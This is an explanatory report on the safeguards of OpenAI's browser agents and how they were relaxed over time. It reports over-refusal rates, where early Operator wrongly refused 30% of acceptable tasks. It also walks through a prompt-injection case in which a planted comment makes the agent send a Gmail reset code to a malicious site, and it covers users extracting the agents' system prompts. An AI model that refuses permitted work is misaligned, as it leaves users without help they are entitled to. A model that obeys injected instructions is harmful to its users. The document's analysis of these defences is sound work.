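# The launch limits on OpenAI's Operator and ChatGPT agent, and which were later relaxed

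## The products and the kinds of limit they launched with

Operator and ChatGPT agent were OpenAI agents that could use a web browser much as a person does to complete tasks such as booking a table or ordering groceries. OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 and ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, with limits on what each would do alone. The agents refused some tasks, stopped for the user's approval before steps such as placing an order, and handed the browser to the user when a site required a password or card number. OpenAI has since replaced both products with ChatGPT Work, so finding out what became of a particular limit means tracing it from one product to the next.

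### How a browser-using agent works

Operator ran on a model called Computer-Using Agent (CUA). OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), a technical post from launch day, describes its operation as a loop. The software passes the model a screenshot of the browser. The model reasons in text about what to do next, taking into account earlier screenshots and actions, then clicks, scrolls or types through a virtual mouse and keyboard. The loop repeats with a new screenshot until the model judges that it has finished or that it needs the user. Because the model works from the pixels on the screen, it can attempt any page that a person could use, without a special connection to the site.

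Operator used a remote browser, separate from the one on the user's computer. ChatGPT agent kept this arrangement and, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), added a text-only browser for quicker reading, a terminal for running code, and access to apps the user had connected, such as Gmail.

At launch the method was unreliable. OpenAI reported that CUA succeeded on 38.1% of tasks in OSWorld, a test of operating a whole computer, compared with 72.4% for people. On WebArena, a set of tasks on imitation shops, forums and similar sites, it scored 58.1% against 78.2% for people. OpenAI also ran a few everyday requests ten times each. CUA entered a shopping list into a to-do app correctly every time, but found a suitable Seattle townhouse only three times. A search for a London concert hall worked eight times when the request included detailed hints about the site, and three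 times when it did not. OpenAI drew up the first limits for this model, which dates from early 2025, and its results are a poor guide to how current models perform.

### Why acting is riskier than answering

An agent's error can take effect before anyone has read it, whereas a chatbot's user still has to decide whether to act on a wrong answer. OpenAI's examples of agent errors range from a typo in an email to buying the wrong item to permanently deleting an important document.

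OpenAI (2025) sorted the risks by source in its system card for o3 Operator, the May 2025 version of the agent. (A system card is the company's published account of a model's safety tests and safeguards.) The user may ask for something harmful, such as help with a fraud. The model may make a mistake and do something the user did not intend. Or a third party may plant instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent reads while working, which is known as prompt injection. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* gives an example of this last risk. A user asks the agent to check a calendar and recent emails and find a restaurant for a group dinner. While searching, the agent comes across a malicious comment and follows its instructions to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to a malicious site.

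According to OpenAI, asking the user for approval, requiring supervision on sensitive sites, and refusing the riskiest tasks all protected against both the model's mistakes and prompt injection. A separate monitoring model also guarded against injection by examining the current screenshot and pausing the agent if it detected something suspicious. If OpenAI stops requiring approval for some action because the model now makes fewer mistakes, it also removes a protection against injection, and the model may not have improved as much at resisting attacks.

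### The sequence of products

- 23 January 2025: OpenAI released Operator as a research preview for US subscribers to its Pro plan, as OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) records.
- 23 May 2025: o3 Operator replaced the original GPT-4o-based model with one based on o3, a newer reasoning model. OpenAI kept the same layered approach to safety.
- 17 July 2025: ChatGPT agent took over Operator's functions, for Pro, Plus and Team subscribers. Enterprise and Edu customers got it on 8 August, according to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025), which also said that the separate Operator site would close within weeks.
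- 21 October 2025: OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT inside it, in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025). Atlas had an agent mode of its own, which OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* recommends for navigating, clicking and multi-step tasks.
- 9 July 2026: OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks across apps, files and websites. On web and mobile it acts on websites through a remote browser, the Cloud browser.
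- 9 August 2026: this was the date OpenAI set for Atlas to stop working. The company had announced the retirement along with ChatGPT Work, and Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related* attributed the target date to James Sun, who had worked on Atlas. OpenAI has since marked the browser as deprecated.
- 13 November 2026: OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a way for agents to pay without seeing the user's card details. It came first to US Pro subscribers through dots, which Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, describes as OpenAI's personal AI agents.

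The end of ChatGPT agent is harder to date, because OpenAI seems not to have announced it in advance. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* for late June to 10 September 2026 cover the retirement of Atlas, group chats, the GPT-4.5 model and an image-making tool, but have no entry for ChatGPT agent. The launch post for ChatGPT Work does not mention it either. OpenAI did put a line at the top of the agent's help page that says "ChatGPT agent is no longer available." The company last edited that page around 14 August 2026, so the withdrawal was official by then, although the page still listed, further down, the plans on which agent mode was "currently available".

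Users had noticed earlier. In the OpenAI community forum thread *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, Bradleycooper reported that the menu entry had vanished and asked why paying users had not been notified. A staff member, Mark G., replied that the company was investigating the agent's availability and suggested typing "@agent" instead. Other users then wrote that this had stopped working too. By 15 July, people in the thread were comparing ChatGPT Work unfavourably with the agent they had lost, and one pointed out that a web search for ChatGPT agent now led to the ChatGPT Work page. Many subscribers had therefore probably lost the agent by mid-July, about a month before that last edit. The forum posts don't show whether OpenAI switched it off for everyone at once.

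### Refusal, confirmation, takeover and watch mode

A refusal means the agent declines a task the user wants done. OpenAI used refusals for two purposes. One was to block harmful or illegal requests, partly through a blocklist that kept Operator away from many gambling sites, adult entertainment, and drug or gun retailers. The other was to keep the agent out of lawful tasks where a mistake would be serious, such as bank transactions or decisions on job applications. OpenAI wrote that the model would decline these higher-risk tasks "for now", which suggests the company already expected to revisit those refusals.

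An agent that asks for confirmation prepares an action, then waits for the user's approval before taking it. OpenAI trained Operator to ask for confirmation before consequential actions, which change something outside the chat, such as making a purchase, sending a message or deleting something.

In takeover mode, the user controls the agent's browser directly. OpenAI trained Operator to request a takeover for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to screen out automated visitors. Users could also take over at any time. Operator did not collect or take screenshots of what they typed during a takeover, so the model did not receive passwords entered this way. Takeovers differ from confirmations, which leave the agent to carry out the step.

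On particularly sensitive sites, such as email and financial services, watch mode paused the agent unless the user was watching. The user did not have to approve each click but could catch errors as they happened.

Refusals and confirmations came largely from the model's training, and a trained model can fail to ask when it should. The software around the model enforced the blocklist and suspended screenshots during a takeover, so these limits did not rely on the model's judgement in the same way.

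When a user asks Operator to order the week's groceries on Instacart, a delivery service that worked with OpenAI on the launch, Operator opens the site and asks the user to take over at the login page. The user enters a password and returns control. Operator then searches for milk and bananas and adds them to the basket. None of the four limits interrupts this step, since the user can still empty the basket. At checkout, the user takes over again to enter a card number. Operator then asks for confirmation before submitting the order. This lets the user notice a mistake, such as six bunches of bananas instead of six bananas. The user might also catch an injection, if hidden text in a product listing had told the agent to add a gift card.

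Watch mode probably wouldn't turn on for Instacart, given OpenAI's examples of sensitive sites. It would turn on if the user then asked Operator to send the receipt to a flatmate by webmail, and Operator would also need the user's confirmation before sending the message. If the user asked Operator to move money out of savings to cover the bill, it was meant to refuse, even with the user's approval.

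Under these terms, a user placing a first order has to step in three times, twice to type and once to approve. That is a fair amount of work for someone who wanted to delegate the shopping. When it launched ChatGPT agent, OpenAI said it would continue "to adjust the amount of oversight required from the user".

### What can happen to a limit

By December 2026, OpenAI may have kept, narrowed or dropped a launch limit, or replaced it with another control that does the same job. For example, OpenAI has kept the confirmation before a grocery order if the agent still stops before every order, narrowed it if the agent stops only for some orders, such as those above a certain price, and dropped it if the agent submits every order without asking. Takeover for passwords has been replaced in the Cloud browser, where users normally type their credentials into a secure sign-in form, according to OpenAI's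 *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*.

Finally, a limit can become a setting, so that the user or a workplace administrator chooses how strict it is. The Cloud browser's permission to visit a new website works this way. Users can review every request, leave the review to ChatGPT unless an address seems unsafe, or allow all sites, which OpenAI advises against. OpenAI's launch posts for Operator describe no such permission, so this setting adds a control rather than loosening one. Narrowing or dropping a limit clearly relaxes it, but whether replacing it or making it a setting does so depends on what the new control allows and which option people choose.

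How often the model obeys a rule can also change while the written rule stays the same. The rule on confirmations did not change when o3 Operator arrived, but by OpenAI's count the model asked for confirmation in 94% of the test cases that called for it, up from 92%. Compliance can also fall under an unchanged rule, and someone who reads only the written policy would miss it.

Limits are also harder to compare when one product replaces another. The same rule can cover more tools and users in a new product. OpenAI said that it had strengthened Operator's controls for ChatGPT agent, but that the agent's overall risk was higher because it had more tools and more users. A replacement can also tighten a limit temporarily. According to the July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the Cloud browser worked only on public pages and stopped whenever a site required a login or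 a payment. ChatGPT agent had handled logins through takeover. One user in the forum thread found that ChatGPT Work could open LinkedIn but could not continue past the sign-in page. OpenAI had described the July restriction only as how the browser worked "at launch", and on 25 August it added sign-in on some websites for Plus and Pro subscribers. A comparison with ChatGPT agent would therefore show a much stricter login limit in early August, but not in September.

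## Tasks the agents were trained to refuse

At launch, Operator was meant to decline two kinds of lawful task, banking transactions and high-stakes decisions. OpenAI's example of a high-stakes decision was deciding on a job application, which is the employer's role. The launch post did not bar Operator from filling in an application for a job seeker. Four months later, OpenAI gave the same two categories for o3 Operator.

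OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) has a longer list. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse to:

- look up or infer personal data that people strongly expect to stay private
- buy or sell regulated goods
- gamble
- transfer money between financial accounts, or help with certain other financial activities that have serious consequences
- make high-stakes decisions, such as those about housing, employment or credit, on the basis of highly sensitive personal data

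ChatGPT agent did not necessarily refuse more than Operator, even though its list was longer. OpenAI had already tested both versions of Operator on searches for sensitive personal data, and Operator's blocklist covered many gambling sites and gun retailers. The July wording on high-stakes decisions is narrower. OpenAI had said that Operator would decline such decisions, with no condition about the data behind them, but for ChatGPT agent it specified only decisions based on highly sensitive data. OpenAI wrote that it had "developed new policies or refined existing policies" for the agent, but did not mention this difference.

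OpenAI also had rules for the agents' users, and enforced them by monitoring for abuse and by warning users or revoking their access. According to Keegan in *OpenAI's "Operator" is here to slowly take over your computer*, the January rules barred users from having Operator make high-stakes decisions that might affect their safety or well-being, automate stock trading, or do political campaigning or lobbying.

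In July, OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* kept the ban on automated trading. It also told users not to automate decisions "without human involvement" in areas including credit, housing, insurance and law enforcement. A landlord could therefore use the agent to help choose a tenant if a person took part in the decision. The guidance did not mention political campaigning, although OpenAI's general usage policies still applied.

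### The instructions that users extracted

A system prompt contains instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's first message. OpenAI did not publish the system prompts for Operator or ChatGPT agent, but users extracted them and posted the results.

*ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025), published three days after Operator's launch, quotes parts of a copy of the prompt that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had obtained. Under these instructions, Operator had to refuse tasks that could cause or facilitate harm, such as theft, fraud or invasion of privacy, and tasks "related to lyrics, alcohol, cigarettes, controlled substances, weapons, or gambling". Willison guessed that lyrics were included because the music industry is quick to sue.

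A GitHub user, Rutledge, posted what appears to be the full text for ChatGPT agent. It allowed the agent to make everyday purchases but, "for legal reasons", not to make bank transfers, open or manage bank accounts, or trade financial instruments such as stocks. The agent could still provide information, such as a comparison of savings accounts. It could not gamble or buy alcohol, tobacco, controlled substances or weapons, but it could buy prescription medication.

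ChatGPT agent's later list omits lyrics and has a narrower rule on alcohol and similar goods. Its instructions ruled out only buying alcohol, whereas Operator's ruled out any task related to alcohol, which, taken literally, includes finding a wine to go with dinner.

Whether the line on prescription medication relaxed anything is less clear. The parts of Operator's prompt that Willison quoted don't mention medicines, so Operator may have been free to order them too. It is also unclear from the line whether the agent could order prescription drugs that are controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers. In its system card, OpenAI ruled out transactions for regulated goods without mentioning an exception for medicines. The only evidence for that exception is Rutledge's copy.

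The extracted text required the agent to refuse to help with a decision about people only if the decision had a high impact on someone other than the user and was also based on listed kinds of sensitive information. The list includes race, religion, health, financial information and employment performance reports. Suppose a manager asks the agent to choose which of 20 applicants to interview. The agent may help if the choice depends on scores in a programming test, but must refuse if it depends on performance reports from the applicants' previous jobs. The rule doesn't apply when a user asks for help choosing their own mortgage, even though the agent would need their financial details, because the decision is about the user.

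Both texts also barred the agent from identifying real people in photographs, even famous ones, and required it to answer that it did not know who they were. This limit affects ordinary tasks, such as finding out who is in an old newspaper picture.

Extracted prompts need some caution because a model can leave out or garble parts of its instructions when it repeats them. Much of Rutledge's copy agrees with the system card, including the bans on account transfers and gambling and the condition about sensitive data, which makes the rest more credible. But Rutledge gave no date for the extraction, and the post was last active in January 2026, so some of the wording may be later than the July launch. Willison's quotations from Operator's prompt don't mention banking, though OpenAI said it had trained Operator to decline banking transactions. Such a rule may have appeared elsewhere in the prompt,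 or OpenAI may have taught it to the model only through training.

In public, OpenAI presented refusals mainly as protection against the model's mistakes, prompt injection and misuse, which a more reliable model could reduce. But if the agent had to refuse bank transfers "for legal reasons", a better model would not be enough to allow them, and OpenAI might need a licensed firm to carry them out. This may explain why trading later reached ChatGPT through brokers' own plugins, though the prompt does not identify the law in question.

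### How often the models refused

OpenAI tested refusals by giving the models tasks they were supposed to decline and counting how often they refused. In May 2025 it also published a rate of wrongful refusals, or over-refusals, where lower is better. The table combines results from the two system cards. A dash means OpenAI gave no figure.

| Test | First Operator | o3 Operator | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
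| **May 2025 card** | | | |
| Refused illicit activities | 97% | 100% | – |
| Refused prohibited financial activities | 97% | 100% | – |
| Refused searches for sensitive personal data | 100% | 100% | – |
| Wrongful refusals | 30% | 13% | – |
| **July 2025 card** | | | |
| Refused privacy-invasive tasks | – | – | 98.5% |
| Refused disallowed financial tasks, such as gambling | – | – | 97% |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 92% | 98% | 89% |
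| Refused high-stakes decisions based on sensitive data | – | – | 10 of 10 |

o3 Operator wrongly refused 13% of acceptable requests in OpenAI's evaluations, down from 30% for the earlier model. This may have felt like a relaxed limit to users, but OpenAI had already wanted the agent to accept these requests. o3 Operator also refused slightly more of the prohibited tasks in the same evaluations, whereas a model that was simply more permissive would probably have refused fewer. o3 Operator was therefore probably better at telling the two kinds of request apart. OpenAI had used the same safety data to teach both models which harmful tasks to refuse, so the improvement may have come from the newer underlying model.

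ChatGPT agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, down from 98% for o3 Operator. OpenAI counted the other 11% as failures, so the drop doesn't show that it had changed the rule. The model followed the rule less reliably in this test, and OpenAI did not explain why.

OpenAI didn't give the number of test cases. If there were 100, the gap between the first Operator's 92% and ChatGPT agent's 89% could easily be due to chance. The nine-point drop from o3 Operator to ChatGPT agent would be much less likely to be.

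OpenAI could also change a rule without changing these figures. If it had decided to allow transfers under $50, for example, it would have removed them from the list of tasks the agent should refuse. The agent could then have scored 98% both before and after the change, even though it now made small transfers it had previously declined. Determining whether OpenAI relaxed a rule therefore requires comparing the rule's wording, or the tasks OpenAI counted as prohibited, as well as the scores.

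For the same reason, it would be a mistake to compare o3 Operator's 100% on "prohibited financial activities" in May with ChatGPT agent's 97% on "disallowed financial activities" in July. OpenAI did not say that the two tests were the same. The confirmation scores it reported for the two Operator models also differ slightly between the cards, so it probably changed at least some of its tests or scoring in between.

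The result for decisions based on sensitive data comes from only ten manual tests. A model that wrongly complied one time in five would still have about an 11% chance of passing all ten. OpenAI published no wrongful-refusal rate for ChatGPT agent's browser tasks, but it reported that the agent still wrongly declined to answer some multiple-choice questions in a test of social bias, despite having enough information to answer them.

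Confirmations reduced some of the risk from missed refusals. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent always asked for approval before completing a financial transaction. If it wrongly agreed to make a transfer, the user would probably get a chance to catch a wrong amount or a payment prompted by injected text. But a user who wanted the transfer would approve it, and the agent was supposed to refuse that user too.

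The first Operator's refusals were also fairly easy to get around. On StrongREJECT, which tests models against known tricks for bypassing refusals, it avoided unsafe answers only 37% of the time, compared with 97% for o3 Operator. ChatGPT agent scored about 99% on OpenAI's July version of the test. These tests involved requests for harmful content, so they are only indirect evidence about bank transfers or purchases. But a determined user may well have had a better chance of getting the first Operator to do a forbidden task than its refusal rates suggest.

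### Whether Operator refused to send email

Email is not a clear case of a refusal that OpenAI later lifted, because accounts from the launch differ. TechCrunch reported that Operator refused to send email and that OpenAI said this would change. But OpenAI wrote in its launch post that Operator "should ask for approval" before finalizing a significant action, such as submitting an order or sending an email.

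The extracted instructions support OpenAI's version. In the text Willison quoted, Operator had to get final confirmation before sending a message, and email is not among the tasks it had to refuse. OpenAI also required users to supervise Operator on email sites, though that would have made sense even if Operator could only read and sort messages.

Operator was able to send email. Keegan reported that in OpenAI's trial of 100 sample tasks, Operator made a consequential mistake 13% of the time, for example by emailing the wrong person. OpenAI said its safeguards reduced the error rate by about 90%. Such mistakes would have given the company a reason to hold email back for a while, which makes TechCrunch's report plausible.

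Both accounts could be right. OpenAI may have written the confirmation rule for the product it intended and temporarily blocked sending in the version it released. The block could have come from training or other software, so it need not have appeared in the system prompt. Or TechCrunch may have seen the model refuse when it should have asked for confirmation, since the first Operator often refused acceptable tasks. The documents don't show which happened.

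From the first week, OpenAI's published rule and the extracted prompt both allowed Operator to send email with the user's approval. OpenAI repeated that rule for o3 Operator in May 2025. By July, ChatGPT agent could send email after asking, with watch mode on if it was using a webmail site. If the first Operator did refuse to send email, OpenAI had ended the refusal within six months, apparently without announcing it. Email is therefore a possible case of a relaxed refusal, though the evidence is weaker than for the narrower rule on high-stakes decisions.

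### The rules in late 2026

OpenAI does not appear to have published a list of tasks that ChatGPT Work refuses. In late November 2026, its *Terms & policies* index still included guidance on using Operator, which it had withdrawn more than a year earlier, but listed no equivalent for ChatGPT Work. OpenAI warns on its Cloud browser help page that ChatGPT "may restrict an action" but gives no examples.

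It is just as unclear whether OpenAI still has its own blocklist. OpenAI told ChatGPT agent users that a blocklist applied to both the agent's browser and its connected apps, but the Cloud browser's help page mentions only blocks that websites impose and ones that users set for themselves. Users have to infer what ChatGPT Work will refuse from general policies and the rules for related features.

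**High-stakes decisions.** This launch category has the clearest current rule. OpenAI's *Usage policies*, which have applied across its products since 29 October 2025, prohibit automating high-stakes decisions "without human review" in sensitive areas, including employment, housing, education, credit, insurance, medicine and law. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, found the same text in October 2026. An employer may therefore have ChatGPT Work sort job applications if a person reviews the outcome. By OpenAI's description, Operator would have declined to make that decision at all. OpenAI has thus narrowed the limit in its written policy, but it has not said whether the current models are still trained to refuse some of these decisions.

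**Bank transfers.** In May 2026 OpenAI let users connect their bank accounts to ChatGPT. Quartz (2026) reported that access was read-only, so ChatGPT could analyse balances and spending but not move money. OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT* lists other things the feature cannot do, including paying bills, opening or closing accounts, making trades and filing taxes. But OpenAI states that these limits apply only to Finances and its connections through Plaid and Experian, which supply the account and credit data.

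The Cloud browser is separate, and it can sign in to some websites. If a user signs in to a bank there and asks for a transfer, ChatGPT should ask for confirmation first, under OpenAI's published rule for payments and other financial commitments. OpenAI has not said whether its earlier refusal of bank transfers applies to ChatGPT Work. Some banks may also block automated browsers, in which case the transfer would fail even if OpenAI allowed it.

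**Securities trading.** There is better evidence that OpenAI relaxed this limit, although its documents conflict. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* of December 2025 prohibited outside developers' apps from carrying out or facilitating money transfers, cryptocurrency transfers or investment transactions through OpenAI's services. By August 2026, OpenAI's plugin directory listed the broker Alpaca. The entry, *Alpaca*, invited users to "execute trades" in natural language, and OpenAI described how the plugin could place orders from a user's prompts.

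Besides Alpaca, a company called Liquid also launched an app for trading directly inside ChatGPT, according to Finance Magnates. OpenAI may have changed its developer terms by then, made exceptions for some firms, or not enforced the ban. It does not seem to have explained the discrepancy.

By 30 November 2026 OpenAI had reworded the Alpaca entry. OpenAI's *Alpaca Live* tells users who want to execute orders to go directly to Alpaca's own trading interface or dashboard. But the entry still has a sample prompt for placing a limit order, which buys a stock only at or below a set price. The prompt asks ChatGPT to restate the details and get confirmation before submitting the order. The sample may be left over from the earlier version, or the plugin may still accept orders. OpenAI's help page on Finances also still mentions third-party plugins that support trades.

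This matters for ChatGPT Work because it can use a plugin instead of the browser when the plugin can do the job. ChatGPT agent's extracted instructions prohibited all stock trades. In August 2026, a ChatGPT user could apparently place one through a broker's plugin, so the limit had loosened for plugins at least, though the November wording may mean that OpenAI has since tightened it. OpenAI doesn't say in its current policies or help pages whether ChatGPT Work will place a trade by clicking through a broker's website. The July 2025 guidance against automated trading covers ChatGPT agent and Operator, which no longer exist.

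OpenAI's current *Service terms* don't resolve this either. A section that ConductAtlas dates to 11 September 2026 describes OpenAI's own financial plugins as "for informational purposes only", but that wording doesn't cover a plugin from an outside broker.

**Gambling and regulated goods.** OpenAI's commerce policies ban merchants in its commerce programme from offering real-money gambling, cannabis and other regulated drugs, and prescription-only medicines. The policies contain no rule on whether the Cloud browser may buy these things on a shop's own website.

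ChatGPT agent's extracted instructions allowed it to buy prescription medicines, while the merchant rules forbid their sale. The two are compatible, because the instructions concerned what the agent could buy for its user and the merchant rules concern who may sell through OpenAI. Neither text establishes whether ChatGPT Work will reorder a prescription from an online pharmacy or place a bet if a user asks. OpenAI has published no sign that it lifted the gambling ban, and the current models may well still refuse to place bets.

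OpenAI's November 2026 service terms make users responsible for transactions by dots (the company's personal AI agents) and by "related agentic features". Users must give appropriate guidance on purchases and monitor their accounts. The terms for these agents don't list any goods the agents must refuse to buy. The service terms do keep one restriction from the extracted prompts, now as a rule for users, who may not use ChatGPT's image features to help identify a person.

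## Asking the user before consequential actions

Operator was supposed to ask for approval once, at the end of a task. The copy of its system prompt that Willison quoted required "final confirmation before the final step of any task with external side effects". The prompt's examples were purchases, deletions, edits to data, appointments, messages, account management and moving files. Operator was not supposed to ask before intermediate steps, such as adding items to a cart.

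A user ordering 20 grocery items would therefore get one approval request at checkout, rather than one for each item. The initial request for groceries didn't count as approval of the order.

OpenAI described the rule more loosely in public. In its launch post, it wrote that Operator should ask before "any significant action". The May and July 2025 system cards refer to actions that "affect the state of the world", and the ChatGPT agent help page refers to "high-impact actions". Taken literally, these phrases cover different actions. Moving a file to another folder changes the state of the world, but few people would call it high-impact. The help page may just be a shorter description of the same rule, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI narrowed the rule.

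The exact list of actions that ChatGPT agent had to confirm with the user is unknown. Rutledge's copy of its instructions mentions a policy of confirming only before the final step, but does not include the policy. It also tells the agent to "go as far as you can" without checking in. If a detail is missing, the agent is to assume a common default, say so and continue. It is to ask only if it cannot safely assume anything.

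These questions about missing details are separate from confirmations. In OpenAI's launch demonstration of Operator, no restaurant table was free at 7 p.m., so Operator asked the user whether 7:45 would work. After the user agreed, it asked again before making the booking. If an agent doesn't ask about missing details, the final confirmation may be the user's only chance to correct a wrong assumption.

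### Tasks without a clear final step

The rule suits online shops, where a single click places the order. Even there, "external side effects" can't mean every change outside the chat, because many shops store the cart on their own servers, so adding an item would count. A cart is harmless because the user can empty it and owes nothing until the order is placed. A rough test for harder cases might be whether a step commits the user to something or affects someone else, but this is an interpretation, since the prompt doesn't define the term.

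Suppose a user asks the agent to update their emergency contact on an employer's website, and the site saves each field as soon as the agent moves to the next one. There is no submit button, so an agent that waits for a final step would finish the job without asking. Since the list includes editing data, the agent should ask before it changes the first field. If the site is only saving a private draft, such as a visa application that the user will submit later, the agent can wait, as it can with a cart. The agent may find it hard to tell from a screenshot which kind of form it is filling in.

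Forms also raise a privacy problem. OpenAI's July card gives the example of an agent typing personal information into an online form when the user hadn't expected to share it. Some pages transmit text before anyone presses submit, so a confirmation at the last step can come too late. ChatGPT agent's extracted instructions had a broader rule that it should ask whenever it was in doubt about revealing the user's information.

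OpenAI checked for such leaks by hand. It reviewed nine scenarios with o3 Operator and found "a low level of residual risk", and ChatGPT agent passed all eight of its tests. These tests are too few to show much about how the agents handle uncommon kinds of form.

Operator should ask before making even a free booking, because appointments are on its list of actions to confirm, but it may not mention a cancellation fee. If it asks whether to book a table for four at 7:45, the user may agree without knowing that the restaurant charges $25 a head for a late cancellation. The part of the prompt that Willison quoted has no instruction to mention such terms. The user could check the booking page before approving, but would need to think of doing so. If the restaurant wanted a card number to hold the table, that would at least trigger a takeover, which might prompt the user to read the conditions.

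In many shared online documents, colleagues see each change as the agent makes it, so an agent that corrects 20 figures and then asks for approval has asked too late. Asking before every correction would be tedious. The requirement to ask first is probably best read as describing all the planned changes and asking once, before making any of them. A mistake is usually easy to undo from the document's version history, although a colleague may already have used the wrong figure.

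OpenAI has since published general guidance that leaves more of this to the model's judgement. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, says that a model should consider which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate" (OpenAI, 2025). This is reasonable for cases like these, but two models could both follow it and still ask at different points.

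### Pauses imposed by the monitor

Apart from the confirmation rule, Operator could also stop when the separate monitoring model suspected a prompt injection. Willison reposted an example from Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, in which the user wanted to caption a meme "I can assist with any user request" on a meme generator site. The monitor flagged the caption as a possible instruction to the agent, so Operator stopped and offered two buttons, "Keep paused" and "Mark safe and resume".

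The monitor pauses the agent because of what is on the screen, even if the next step is harmless and would not normally need approval, such as typing a meme caption. The model triggers a confirmation because of what it is about to do, such as sending an email. The two may look much alike to a user, since both require a click before the agent continues.

Confirmations and the separate monitor fail in different ways. The model doing the task has to recognise when to ask for confirmation, and hidden instructions on a page might stop it from asking. The monitor can still stop an agent that has been misled this way. OpenAI called the monitor its "primary layer of defense" against prompt injection in May 2025, and listed confirmations among the "base layers".

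Under the extracted prompts, both Operator and ChatGPT agent had to check with the user before following instructions found on a website or in an email. ChatGPT agent had to do so immediately, without waiting for the final step. So the model itself could also interrupt a task because of something on the screen.

*Analyzing OpenAI Operator* (2025), which draws on OpenAI's release notes, reports that OpenAI made the safety monitor more precise on 12 February 2025, so that users saw fewer safety prompts, and on 25 February added a one-click "Confirm" button for approving the agent's actions. OpenAI's own notes from those weeks no longer seem to be online, so the evidence for both changes is second-hand.

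If the account is right, neither change relaxed the confirmation rule. A more precise monitor should raise fewer false alarms like the one about the meme. But a monitor that missed more attacks would also produce fewer prompts, and the account has no figures to rule this out. The button made approvals quicker without removing any.

### How often the agents asked

OpenAI tested the rule by measuring confirmation recall, which is how often the model asked for confirmation when an action required it. It published two sets of results in 2025, which differ slightly.

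| Source | First Operator | o3 Operator | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 card | 92% | 94% | – |
| July 2025 card | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |

The July scores for the two Operator models are between one and two points lower than the May scores. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, since 90.8% rounds to 91% and 92.1% to 92%. In May, OpenAI wrote that it had rerun the evaluation it used for the first Operator. In July, it gave the new figures without mentioning the old ones. It may have changed the test cases or the scoring, or rerun the models and got different results.

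The safest comparison is within the July row, where ChatGPT agent is about level with the first Operator and 1.1 points below o3 Operator. That gap is too small to show that ChatGPT agent was worse at asking. OpenAI didn't say how many cases it used, but if it tested each model on a separate sample, it would need roughly 5,000 per model to clearly distinguish a gap of this size from chance.

OpenAI also wrote that the 91.0% was "an underestimate of the true confirmation rate", because a large fraction of the failures were false negatives. This probably means the scoring often recorded a miss when the agent had behaved correctly. If half of the recorded misses were wrong, the true rate would be 95.5%. OpenAI said this only about ChatGPT agent's score, but the same problem may have lowered the Operator scores too. If so, correcting it would raise all three scores and might not change their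 order.

Recall also doesn't count unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100% and be almost useless. These figures show only how often an agent failed to ask when it should have.

OpenAI reported separate results for actions it considered critical. ChatGPT agent asked before 100% of financial transactions and changes to permissions (such as who can open a document in cloud storage), and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. o3 Operator had also asked before every financial transaction in its May test. OpenAI wrote that Operator "now" did so, which suggests that the first version had missed some.

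OpenAI did not publish how many payments it tested, so there could still be a low failure rate despite the perfect score. The 99.9% score for high-stakes messages implies at least several hundred trials, because one miss in a smaller set would have produced a lower score.

### Several actions in one task

A small chance of missing a confirmation adds up over a long task. Suppose a user who has moved house asks ChatGPT agent to change their address on five websites, and each change needs approval. If the agent asks 91% of the time, and each change is independent of the others, the chance that it asks all five times is:

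0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91 ≈ 0.62

So the agent would make at least one change without approval in about 38% of such tasks.

The real figure may well be higher. If ChatGPT agent's true confirmation rate were 95.5%, for example, it would ask all five times in 79% of tasks. Its decisions to ask are also unlikely to be fully independent. An agent that wrongly treats one address change as an intermediate step will probably treat the next one the same way. That would concentrate the misses in fewer tasks, so more tasks would have none. In the extreme case, where the agent asks either every time or never, 91% of tasks would have all five confirmations.

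In OpenAI's critical-action tests, ChatGPT agent asked before every purchase, so this calculation does not mean that an agent making five purchases had a 38% chance of making one without asking. It asked before 99.9% of high-stakes messages, which gives a 99.5% chance that it would ask before each of five such messages. The missed confirmations must have been mainly for other actions, perhaps edits, appointments or moved files.

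This also means the agent may have been less reliable on those other actions than the average suggests. If critical actions made up a fifth of the general test, and the agent asked before all of them, it asked before only about 89% of the rest. The chance that it would ask before all five of five such actions would then fall to about 55%. OpenAI didn't say whether the general test included critical actions, so this is just an illustration.

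Deletions are the main worry because they can be permanent and there is no separate 2025 score for how often ChatGPT agent asked before deleting something. They were on Operator's list, but OpenAI's critical-action results cover only payments, permissions and messages.

Harm requires a missed confirmation and either a mistake or an attack in the same step. If the agent enters the correct new address without asking, it has broken the rule, but the user has what they wanted.

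### Results from 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) introduced a new version of the confirmation test. OpenAI had also moved the confirmation rule from the model's training into written instructions that the company could adjust. It ran the new test on two older models too, and the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) added GPT-5.5.

| Model | Asked before financial transactions | Asked before high-stakes messages | General confirmations |
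|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 99% | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 98% | 94% |

Because the test changed, ChatGPT agent's 91% and GPT-5.5's 94% don't show that the newer model asks more reliably. Both models nearly always ask before payments and important messages but miss some of the other confirmations. At 94%, the chance of getting all five confirmations in the address example would be about 73%.

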